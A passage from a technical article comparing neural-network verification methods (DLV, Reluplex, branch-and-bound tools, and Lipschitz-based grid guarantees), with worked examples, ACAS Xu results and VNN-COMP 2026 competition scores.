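1. It computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, from the ranges in the previous layer.
2. If the output's range lies entirely within the permitted values, the program returns "holds" and stops.
3. Otherwise it searches the layers for a counterexample. If it finds one that comes from an input in the region, it returns "violated" and the counterexample.
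4. If it finds none, it still returns "violated", with the computed range in place of a counterexample.

The program therefore never returns "holds" just because its search found nothing. For the network with the bump, the computed range of f is −1 to 1. This extends beyond 0.05, so the program returns "violated" even if its search finds nothing. This is correct, whereas the original procedure could have declared the network safe.

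The drawback is false alarms. Meng and colleagues illustrate several methods on a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, whose label never changes in that region. Range calculations are too coarse to prove this, because they allow the right label's score to fall as much as 0.5 below the other label's. The program by Liu and colleagues would therefore return "violated", although no counterexample exists. The original DLV, with a step of 1 in each direction, would test nine points, find the same label at each and correctly report "safe". But it would have no better grounds for this verdict than for its false verdict on the network with the bump.

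Liu and colleagues report only one result for their version. They checked whether the output of a toy network, with two hidden layers of two units each, stayed within certain limits. The program returned "holds" in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the 15 other methods in the test gave the same answer. Only the range calculation can produce that answer, so the program never reached the layer-by-layer search. They didn't run this version on their larger networks, which recognise digits or advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

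## Reluplex and DLV compared

A group from Stanford University presented the verifier Reluplex at the same conference where Huang and colleagues presented DLV. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and the tool, whose name is short for "ReLU with Simplex". Reluplex turns the whole network into a single problem for a solver and covers every point in a region instead of testing a selection. Its "safe" verdicts therefore apply to the entire region, barring rounding errors.

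### How Reluplex works

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output. Linear equations link each weighted sum to the outputs of the previous layer, and a separate constraint requires each output to equal max(0, sum). The user adds bounds on the network's inputs, and bounds on its outputs that describe a violation of the property. As in other SMT-based verification, a solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists shows that the property holds.

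The *simplex* algorithm is a standard method for problems that contain only linear equations and bounds on variables. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the bounds. It then moves one variable back within its bounds and adjusts others so that the equations still hold, which may push another variable out of its bounds. The equations express some variables in terms of the rest, and only the rest can move freely, so the algorithm often has to rewrite the equations first so that two variables swap roles. This swap is called a *pivot*. The algorithm stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no other variable can move to bring it back. The second case proves that there is no solution.

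Reluplex handles a broken ReLU much as it handles a broken bound. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from max(0, sum), then repairs the mismatch by changing one of the two values.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose weighted sums are x and −x. The output y adds up the outputs of the two units. Can y be between 0.5 and 1 if x is between 0 and 1? Reluplex starts with every value at 0:

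1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, the first unit's output rises to 0.5.
3. The first unit's weighted sum is still 0, which breaks its ReLU. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum equals x, so x rises to 0.5.
5. The second unit's sum equals −x, so it falls to −0.5. Its output is 0, as it should be.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution. (Katz and colleagues write that this network always outputs its input. In fact it outputs the absolute value of x, but for inputs between 0 and 1 the two are the same.)

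Repairs can repeat endlessly, because fixing one unit may break another. Once Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it *splits* the problem into the unit's two cases, active (a sum of at least 0) and inactive (a sum of at most 0). In each case, the unit's constraint is linear. The original problem has no solution only if neither case has one.

Reluplex also avoids some splits. It repeatedly tightens each variable's bounds using the bounds on the others, and if these show that a unit's sum can't be negative, it rules out the inactive case without a split. When bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth is the cause, it abandons the last three immediately.

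### The hidden label change, case by case

DLV's procedure can wrongly return "safe" for the network with a bump between the grid points, but this problem is easy to solve by cases. The question is whether any x between −1 and 1 gets the label B, which requires f(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6) to exceed 0.05.

Three units have eight combinations of active and inactive, but four of them are contradictory. For example, the second unit is active only from 0.5 upwards, where the first can't be inactive. In each of the other four, f is linear:

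| Active units | Range of x | f(x) | Inputs that get B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 to 0.4 | 0 | None |
| First | 0.4 to 0.5 | x − 0.4 | Above 0.45 |
| First and second | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 − x | Below 0.55 |
| All three | 0.6 to 1 | 0 | None |

A solver has to find only one solution, such as x = 0.5, so the width of the B interval makes no difference. The same four cases would still reveal it with a threshold of 0.0999.

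Reluplex may not need to split. Starting from x = 0, where f is 0, it can raise the first unit's output to 0.06. The unit's sum must then also be 0.06, which moves x to 0.46. The other two units are inactive there, so every constraint holds and f is 0.06.

If Reluplex instead raised the third unit's output to 0.06, x would move to 0.66. All three units would then be active, and correcting their outputs would return f to 0. If such repairs kept failing, Reluplex would split on the third unit, considering its active and inactive cases separately. The active case requires x to be at least 0.6, which also makes the other two units active. Since f is then always 0, Reluplex can drop that case and continue with x up to 0.6.

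The same table gives a proof of safety if the threshold is 0.15. With only the first unit active, x would have to be above 0.55 and at most 0.5. With the first two active, x would have to be below 0.45 and at least 0.5. No case has a solution, so every real number from −1 to 1 gets A. The range calculation in Liu and colleagues' version of DLV cannot prove this, because it allows f to be as high as 1.

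### Tests on collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. The system's developers found that they could replace the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB in total.

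Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs score "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

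Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems, all of which had a solution. Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds. With a limit of four hours per problem, the linear-programming solver Gurobi solved three. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. DLV relies on Z3, so this result supports Huang and colleagues' decision to give the solver one layer at a time.

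The main test covered ten properties, some for a single network and some for nearly all of them. Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. These proofs took 5 to 11 minutes per network on average. Another property took 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and Reluplex failed to settle it for four more.

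In 35 of the refutations, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even though the other aircraft was far away and much slower. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining refutation confirmed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

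In theory, 300 ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases, but Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network for one of the properties with another aircraft ahead. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, its tighter bounds determined the cases of all the others.

The Reluplex paper also tests local robustness, the property DLV is meant to check. It takes five arbitrary inputs to one network and asks whether the network's advice stays the same within a maximum distance of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1. Reluplex proved three inputs robust at every distance. It proved the other two robust up to 0.025 but found counterexamples from 0.05 onwards. The total was 19 proofs and six counterexamples.

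Reluplex took much longer to verify larger regions. For one of the robust inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1. A DLV grid over all five input variables, with one step each way, would have 243 points at any of these distances, and a computer could test them almost instantly. The number of points stays the same because the gaps between them widen as the region grows.

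Reluplex can also check a broader property, which Katz and colleagues call global robustness. They use two copies of the network and ask whether any two inputs within a set distance of each other can produce scores that differ by more than a set amount. Since this compares scores instead of labels, a network can pass the test even if some inputs lie right beside a boundary between labels. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs can be anywhere in the input space, so Katz and colleagues managed such proofs only for small networks.

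### What limits Reluplex

Reluplex works only for networks whose non-linear functions are ReLUs. Katz and colleagues expected the method to extend to other functions made of linear pieces, such as max-pooling.

The running time is a more basic limit. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is *NP-complete*. This places it in a large class of problems for which every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They show this by turning another problem in the class, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

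1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results, so with n clauses its output can reach n only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem. (The inputs also have to be close to 0 or 1, which takes a few more ReLUs. The condition in the 2017 paper mistakenly lets an input of 0.5 through, but a slightly stricter one works.)

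The third limit is arithmetic. SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, but a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic would make them at least ten times slower. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers instead. After every 5,000 pivots it measures the accumulated error, and if the error exceeds a millionth, it rebuilds its equations from the original ones. Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". They proved that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

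Rounding errors can lead to wrong verdicts in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network and searched efficiently for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to return wrong results.

### What each group wrote about the other

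Katz and colleagues, citing the first preprint on DLV, objected that DLV's "safe" verdicts hold only if the finite set of points it checks correctly represents the continuous region. They wrote that Reluplex "can guarantee that there are no irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

The objection is correct, as the bump in the DLV paper's small two-dimensional example shows. The first grid missed a label change there. Reluplex's verdicts also depend on an assumption, that rounding errors don't affect them, but it is a much smaller one. Reluplex rebuilds its equations if the accumulated error exceeds a millionth, whereas neighbouring grid values in DLV's image experiments were 1.0 apart.

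Huang and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper. They accepted that Reluplex can check more general properties than DLV but pointed out that it handles only ReLUs. They also wrote that the benefits of treating the region as continuous "are not yet clear". Their reason was an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that networks produce adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly, so many small changes add up. For example, if a score is the weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 7.84.

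If a network were exactly linear across the region, a full grid would be enough, because any label change would appear at a corner. But the argument gives only one way adversarial examples can arise, and others may arise differently. DLV's shortcuts could also miss the label change in the example, because a group of five pixels can raise the score by only 0.05. To find it, DLV would have to carry the right changes over from group to group.

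### How many ReLUs the digit network has

Huang and colleagues also doubted that encoding the full network could scale. They contrasted Reluplex's 300 ReLUs with the 630,016 they reported for their own handwritten-digit network.

That figure is about 16 times too high. The DLV paper reports two convolutional layers, 21,632 units in the first layer and 600,810 parameters in total. A common design for this task matches these numbers exactly. It has two convolutional layers with 32 pattern detectors each, which look at three-by-three patches, then max-pooling over two-by-two patches, a layer of 128 units, and ten outputs:

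| Layer | Parameters | ReLU units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolutional layer | 320 | 21,632 |
| Second convolutional layer | 9,248 | 18,432 |
| Layer of 128 units | 589,952 | 128 |
| Output layer | 1,290 | 0 |
| Total | 600,810 | 40,192 |

The error probably comes from adding the third row's 589,952 parameters, instead of its 128 units, to the units of the two convolutional layers, which gives exactly 630,016.

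The network had 40,192 ReLUs, about 134 times as many as the networks Reluplex had handled, rather than 2,100 times. The doubt was still reasonable in 2017, but the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier has to split only on units that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Smaller regions have fewer such units. In the network with the bump, for example, all three units are inactive for inputs between −1 and 0.3, so no split is necessary.

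The two tools, as their developers presented them in 2017, compare as follows:

| | DLV | Reluplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does any tested variant of this image get another label? | Can any input within these bounds produce an output within those bounds? |
| Activation functions | ReLU and smooth S-shaped functions | ReLU only |
| Largest network in the tests | 138 million parameters | 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters |
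| Meaning of "safe" | No label change at the points searched | No violation anywhere in the region, if rounding errors did no harm |
| Main cost | Grid points, which multiply with each dimension in a group | Case splits, which can double with each ReLU |

### Whether whole-network verification scaled

Verifiers that analyse the full network can now handle much larger networks, but the leading tools no longer use Reluplex's method. They calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Each unit's upper and lower bounds are linear functions of the input. These are better than plain ranges, which ignore that different units depend on the same input. In the network with the bump, for x between 0.6 and 1, plain ranges allow f to be as high as 0.8, while with linear bounds the three terms cancel and the result is exactly 0.

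If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier divides the region or splits a unit into its two cases, then calculates new bounds for each part. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, keeps Reluplex's case splits but replaces the simplex calculation with one that takes less computation and that a graphics processor can do for many parts at once.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) made further use of the splits. For example, if the second unit of the network with the bump is inactive, x can be at most 0.5. Limiting the input to this range shows that the third unit must be inactive too. In some tests, this idea reduced the number of parts by 96%. One of the paper's methods for tightening bounds was about 880 times as fast as Gurobi stopped after ten steps of the simplex method, and similarly accurate. It is part of αβ-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

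Such tools have since become much faster. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the 2026 competition included the ten original ACAS Xu properties, four of them applied to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Those 45 problems presumably test the property for which Reluplex needed hours per network and timed out on four networks. Better hardware explains part of the difference, since PyRAT had a graphics processor.

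αβ-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network on which Huang and colleagues tried DLV. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. They don't settle whether DLV's "safe" verdict for a street sign was right, because that verdict concerned changes to hidden values. But they show that a network with 138 million parameters is not out of reach for a verifier that analyses all of it.

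Other problems remained unsolved. These are some of αβ-CROWN's results:

| Problems | Total | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, a newer type of image network | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
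| Road signs, networks with weights of 1 and −1 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The proposers of several of these sets deliberately removed easy problems, so the proportions aren't typical. For the classifiers trained to be provably robust, they had first run αβ-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and only 5% timed out. Still, the unsettled cases involve networks far smaller than VGG16, including the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Whether a verifier succeeds therefore depends on the type of network, its training and the size of the region, as well as the size of the network.

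Huang and colleagues' doubt about scale was thus justified in 2017, but it didn't hold up. Analysing the full network turned out to work on large image classifiers, at least for some regions, while still covering the space between grid points.

### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

"Safe" verdicts are harder to check. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false "safe" verdicts. In the main part of the 2026 competition, αβ-CROWN received one penalty, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. The early prototype Agate received 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

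One competitor, SobolBox, resembles DLV in judging a region by a finite number of points. It spreads test points across the region, searches further around the most extreme outputs, and can return "safe" if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu problems, SobolBox returned 115 correct "safe" verdicts and no wrong ones. On a set of image-generating networks, it received two penalties, probably for "safe" verdicts on problems where other tools found counterexamples. The networks in both sets have only five inputs, so even with few inputs, accurate verdicts on one kind of network don't guarantee accurate verdicts on another.

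A tool loses points for a false "safe" verdict only if somebody can show that the verdict is false. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned "safe" for all 200 problems, while αβ-CROWN could prove only 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. This could be real progress or a bug, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. The proposers of this set had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

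The 3-SAT construction from the Reluplex paper inspired one remedy. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT problems into networks, so the right answer to each verification problem is known in advance. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier, received 14 penalties on the same set.

Rounding complicates even the counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses its conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's "safe" verdict.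 The organisers acknowledge that this software rounds too, so a borderline case could turn out differently elsewhere.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested making "safe" verdicts more trustworthy by repeating the final calculations in exact arithmetic and by producing proofs that a separate program can check. For the network with the bump and a threshold of 0.15, the verifier would output its list of cases with a contradiction for each, such as "x is above 0.55 and at most 0.5". A short program using exact fractions could then confirm that the list is complete and every contradiction is real, so users wouldn't have to trust the much more complicated verifier.

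Two of Reluplex's developers, Katz and Clark Barrett, later worked on such proofs with Omri Isac and Min Zhang. VNN-COMP's organisers describe requiring them for every "safe" verdict as a longer-term goal. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, received no penalties. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write the verifier over two months. Proofs would let a user check its "safe" verdicts with only a proof checker, without relying on its competition record or reading its code.

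## Guarantees for the space between grid points

Exact verifiers cover the space between grid points by working through the network's linear pieces. DLV's developers and their collaborators instead kept the grid and looked for a condition under which the label at a grid point also holds for all the inputs around it. A program can check this condition, though not minimality, if the user supplies a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input.

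### From a rate of change to a step size

In the network with the bump, f never rises or falls more steeply than 1, so K = 1. At x = 0, f is 0, which is 0.05 below the threshold for label B. f therefore cannot exceed the threshold within 0.05 of x = 0, and every input from −0.05 to 0.05 gets A. Inputs within 0.05 of x = 1 also get A. If the grid has no points between 0 and 1, nine tenths of that interval remains unproved. A program that did this calculation would report that its grid was too coarse, whereas DLV would return "safe".

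A classifier's *margin* at an input x, written g(x), is its confidence in its chosen label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K, then every input closer to x than g(x)/K gets the same label as x.

On a grid with step τ, the centre of a cell is the point furthest from the corners. In n dimensions its L2 distance from each corner is ½√n × τ. A full search therefore proves a region safe if every grid point has the right label and

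½√n × τ < g(x)/K at every grid point x.

Suppose the images have 784 pixels, the margin is 0.9 at every grid point, and K is 10. Half the square root of 784 is 14, so the centre of a cell is 14τ from its corners. Each test guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.9/10 = 0.09. The step τ must therefore be below 0.09/14 ≈ 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels in an 8-bit image.

If each pixel can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the number of tests depends on how many pixels vary:

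| Pixels varied | Distance to a cell's centre | Limit on τ | Values per pixel | Grid points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | τ | 0.09 | 5 | 625 |
| 8 | 1.41τ | 0.064 | 5 | 390,625 |
| 16 | 2τ | 0.045 | 7 | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 5τ | 0.018 | 13 | 2.5 × 10¹¹¹ |
| 784 | 14τ | 0.0064 | 33 | 3 × 10¹¹⁹⁰ |

At a billion tests per second, checking 16 pixels takes about nine hours and checking 100 is infeasible. With all 784 pixels, the grid is hardly coarser than the complete list of stored pictures, which has 51 values per pixel over the same range. The table's figures are also optimistic, because a small margin at one grid point requires a finer grid everywhere. If the margin fell to 0.09 at any point, τ would have to be ten times smaller.

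Arranging the points more cleverly would not make the method practical. A single test of the original image proves the classification of every image within 0.09 of it. A ball with twice that radius has 2⁷⁸⁴ times the volume, so if every pixel can increase or decrease, covering the ball takes at least 10²³⁶ tests that each cover a radius of 0.09.

### The first version: a grid and a game

Wicker and colleagues published an early form of this argument with their tool SafeCV. They call a grid image a *misclassification aggregator* for a distance β if the grid image must be mislabelled whenever any image within β of it is. A correctly labelled aggregator therefore has no mislabelled image within β. Under their Theorem 3, no adversarial example exists within d of the original image if all grid images are aggregators for τ/2 and the nearest adversarial grid image is further than d from the original.

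Theorem 4 turns this into a condition on the step:

τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ.

Here ħ is a Lipschitz constant for the network's confidence, measured with L1 distance. The gap ℓ is the smallest amount by which the network's confidence in an image's label can differ between that image and one with a different label.

One of this condition's two faults is that its proof wrongly assumes every image lies within an L1 distance of τ/2 from some grid image. In two dimensions with τ = 1, the centre of a cell differs from each corner by 0.5 in both coordinates, so its L1 distance from each corner is 1, twice the assumed maximum. With 784 pixels, the distance is 392τ, which is 784 times the assumed maximum.

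The other fault is in ℓ. If pixels can take any real value, two images on opposite sides of a label boundary can be arbitrarily close, so their confidences can be almost equal. The gap ℓ is then 0, and no step is small enough. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but the smallest gap in a sample is never below the true minimum and may be above it. If it is above, the estimate permits steps that are too long.

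The search is organised as a game between two players who take turns. The first player chooses a feature of the picture, and the second chooses pixels within it and makes them lighter or darker. The features come from SIFT, an older image-processing method that finds distinctive light and dark spots without using the network. If the two players cooperate and play optimally, they reach the nearest adversarial image on the grid (Theorem 2). Monte Carlo tree search approximates optimal play.

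The game worked well as an attack. Wicker and colleagues tried it on the network that won a traffic-light recognition contest run by the company Nexar, with an accuracy above 90%. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values altered the label, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image. They also made the network label green all 500 images that it had not originally labelled green, by changing 3.23 values on average. In one picture, changing a single pixel switched the label from red to green with 90% confidence.

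These experiments did not test the guarantee, because each move set a value to 0 or 1, which is far too coarse for any useful Lipschitz condition. Wicker and colleagues concluded that they had "not yet found a network that is safe".

### The maximum safe radius

Wu and colleagues corrected both faults. They also broadened the question from whether a fixed neighbourhood is safe to how large the *maximum safe radius* is, which is the distance from the original image to its nearest adversarial example. They search up to a preset limit d.

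Let R be this radius, and let R(τ) be the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Since a grid point is also an image, R can't be larger than R(τ). For the other direction, Wu and colleagues use the diagonal of a cell, D, which is nτ for L1 distance, √n × τ for L2 and τ for the maximum distance. Their Theorem 1 states that

R(τ) − ½D ≤ R ≤ R(τ)

if every grid point x within the limit satisfies

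D ≤ 2g(x) / (ħ₁ + ħ₂),

where ħ₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the confidence in x's own label and ħ₂ is the largest constant for any other label. The sum appears because one confidence can fall while the other rises. In the example with 784 pixels, this sum takes the place of K = 10.

With the maximum distance, D doesn't grow with the number of pixels, but the network's constant may. Moving all 784 pixels by 1 is a maximum distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 28, so a network with a constant of 10 for L2 can have a constant of up to 280 for the maximum distance. At 280, the limit on τ is the same as for L2.

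The condition in Theorem 1 is also strong, because it can hold at every grid point only if the region contains no adversarial example. With the numbers in the example, a grid point that meets the condition shares its label with everything closer than 14τ, including its neighbours on the grid, which are only τ away. If those neighbours also meet the condition, their own neighbours have the same label, and so on across the region. The theorem is therefore useful for proving a region safe, but it can't measure the distance to an adversarial example inside the region.

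The search could fix this by treating any grid point with too small a margin as if it were adversarial. Any real adversarial example lies within ½D of such a point or of a mislabelled one. If the nearest point of either kind is at distance r from the input, the maximum safe radius is at least r − ½D, whatever the margins elsewhere.

### Closing in from both sides

A full search takes too long, so Wu and colleagues' tool DeepGame computes an upper and a lower bound that improve as it runs. The upper bound is the distance to the nearest adversarial example that Monte Carlo tree search has found so far.

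The lower bound comes from A* search, a method best known for finding shortest routes. For each altered image, DeepGame adds the distance already covered to the least distance that could remain before the label changes, which is g(x)/(ħ₁ + ħ₂). It always continues from the image with the smallest sum. If the sums never overestimate the full distance, the search can't miss a nearer adversarial grid point. Steps away from the original add up under L1 distance but not under L2, where one step in each of two pixels leads to a point 1.41τ from the original while the sum counts 2τ. The L2 result is therefore not strictly a lower bound. Even a correct lower bound would apply only to the grid, and the true radius could be smaller by up to ½D.

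For one image of a handwritten four, DeepGame reported an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012 in L2 distance. The upper bound corresponds to turning eight pixels from black to white, and the lower bound to changing one pixel by three grey levels. The bounds differ by a factor of more than 200, so they leave the network's robustness at that image largely uncertain. Each round of tree search took minutes, while rounds of A* took minutes at first and hours later.

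Wu and colleagues also tested how the gap depends on the number of pixels. They divided the same picture into ten features and allowed changes in two of them, then in more, with a fixed number of search rounds each time. The gap widened as they added features, because the running time is polynomial in d/τ but exponential in the number of dimensions (their Theorem 5).

In a second version of the game, the players compete. The first player chooses features to make the label as hard to change as possible, which shows whether some part of the picture is safe to alter. For a photograph of a ship, divided into ten features, DeepGame found that every feature could be used to change the label once the L2 distance exceeded 1.75. At a distance of 0.48, at least one feature was still robust.

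### Choosing the points along the way

A fixed grid wastes tests where the margin is large. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska drop the grid and use the results so far to choose the next test. Their tool, DeepGO, computes the range of an output's values over a region.

The network with the bump shows how this works. Suppose the threshold for B is 0.15, so that the network is safe, and suppose K = 2 is known to be a valid bound. At 0 and 1, f is 0. Between them, f can't exceed 2x or 2(1 − x), and these two lines meet at a height of 1 above x = 0.5. That is the highest value still possible, so DeepGO would test 0.5 next. Each test replaces one peak with two lower ones, and the bound takes the shape of saw teeth:

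| Round | Points tested | f at these points | Highest value still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.275 and 0.725 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.1375 and 0.8625 | 0 | |
| | 0.4125 and 0.5875 | 0.0125 | 0.144 |

Nine tests are enough to prove that f stays below 0.15 from 0 to 1. With the same K, a fixed grid that includes 0.5 needs a step of 0.05, and therefore 21 tests, because the margin at 0.5 is only 0.05.

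DeepGO handles several pixels by nesting the searches. Each test of a value for the first pixel requires a complete search over the second, and so on for the remaining pixels. If every level took nine tests, eight pixels would take 9⁸, or about 43 million tests.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska varied eight pixels in their image experiments, each over the full range from black to white. They used seven networks with 5 to 19 layers and pictures of digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. For one picture of a zero, the confidence in "zero" never fell below 74.36%, so the label could not change. For a picture of a nine and a different network, the confidence in "nine" could fall to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe in every case they tried.

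On six small networks with two inputs, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average. The earlier tool SHERLOCK took 36 times as long, and Reluplex timed out on four of the six. The times for the other tools came from another paper and were measured on a more powerful computer. Network size affects DeepGO's running time much less than it affects theirs, because DeepGO only has to run the network, but the number of varied pixels affects it more. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska prove that their problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that change, whereas the corresponding result for Reluplex is in the number of hidden units.

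### Where the constant comes from

To guarantee the minimality that Huang and colleagues discuss in their survey, the user needs a proven upper bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant and a grid step small enough for that bound. Knowing that a constant exists is not enough, since all the image classifiers in these papers have one. Wu and colleagues assume that such a bound is available and leave its calculation to other tools.

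Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, even a good approximation is intractable. In practice, there are two ways to estimate the constant, one that errs high and one that errs low.

Sampling can underestimate the constant. The method CLEVER measures the gradient at random points near an image and uses statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope. Huang and colleagues' survey cites Ian Goodfellow's objection that the method has a soundness problem because it yields only a statistical estimate.

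DeepGO has the same weakness when it uses its optional speed-up, which replaces K with the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points, multiplied by a factor η above 1. If the tested points of the bump function are −1, 0 and 1, all the slopes are 0, so the estimate of K is 0 for any η. The upper and lower bounds then coincide, and the search ends without finding the bump, which is the kind of miss the Lipschitz constant was supposed to prevent. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska argue that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many points, but the algorithm stops after finitely many.

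Certified bounds are never too small, but they can be far too large. The simplest bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. For the network with the bump, the factors are √3 and √6, so the bound is 4.24, although the true constant is 1. An overestimate makes the grid finer in every dimension, so a bound 4.24 times too large means that a search over eight dimensions needs about 105,000 times as many points.

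This gets worse in deeper networks. Luo and colleagues describe an estimate that the product is too large by a factor of about π for each layer after the first, if the layers' most sensitive directions are independent. For ten layers, that is a factor of nearly 30,000. The constants for individual layers can also be too large. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska used ½ for the S-shaped sigmoid function, while Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is ¼. The larger value is safe, but it doubles the bound at every sigmoid layer.

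Methods that treat the layers together give better certified bounds. LipSDP, from 2019, turns the task into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle reliably but that takes a lot of computation for deep networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a version of LipSDP that gives tighter bounds than the product. This version restricts one of the original method's matrices to its diagonal, because other researchers had found counterexamples showing that the published guarantee for the unrestricted form does not always hold.

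*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. It also calculates the constant for a chosen region instead of for all possible inputs, which suits robustness checks because the constant only has to hold within the neighbourhood. On very small regions, the bound comes close to the exact slope at the centre. In the network with the bump, the constant is 0 for inputs from −1 to 0.3, so a single test is enough for that whole interval.

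Reducing the constant K helps far more than adding grid points. In the example with 784 pixels, lowering K from 10 to 5 doubles the distance that one test proves safe, from 0.09 to 0.18. Covering the same distance with additional tests would have taken at least 10²³⁶ of them. If the local constant is small enough, testing only the original image is sufficient.

### What was left of DLV

The later tools SafeCV and DeepGame reuse much of DLV's search. They still change an image by fixed steps, group its dimensions into features and use Monte Carlo tree search to choose among the features. They get the features from SIFT or from the pixels' influence on the output, rather than from extreme activations as DLV does. The guarantee no longer depends on the features being independent, because a full search in the cooperative game includes every combination of changes across features.

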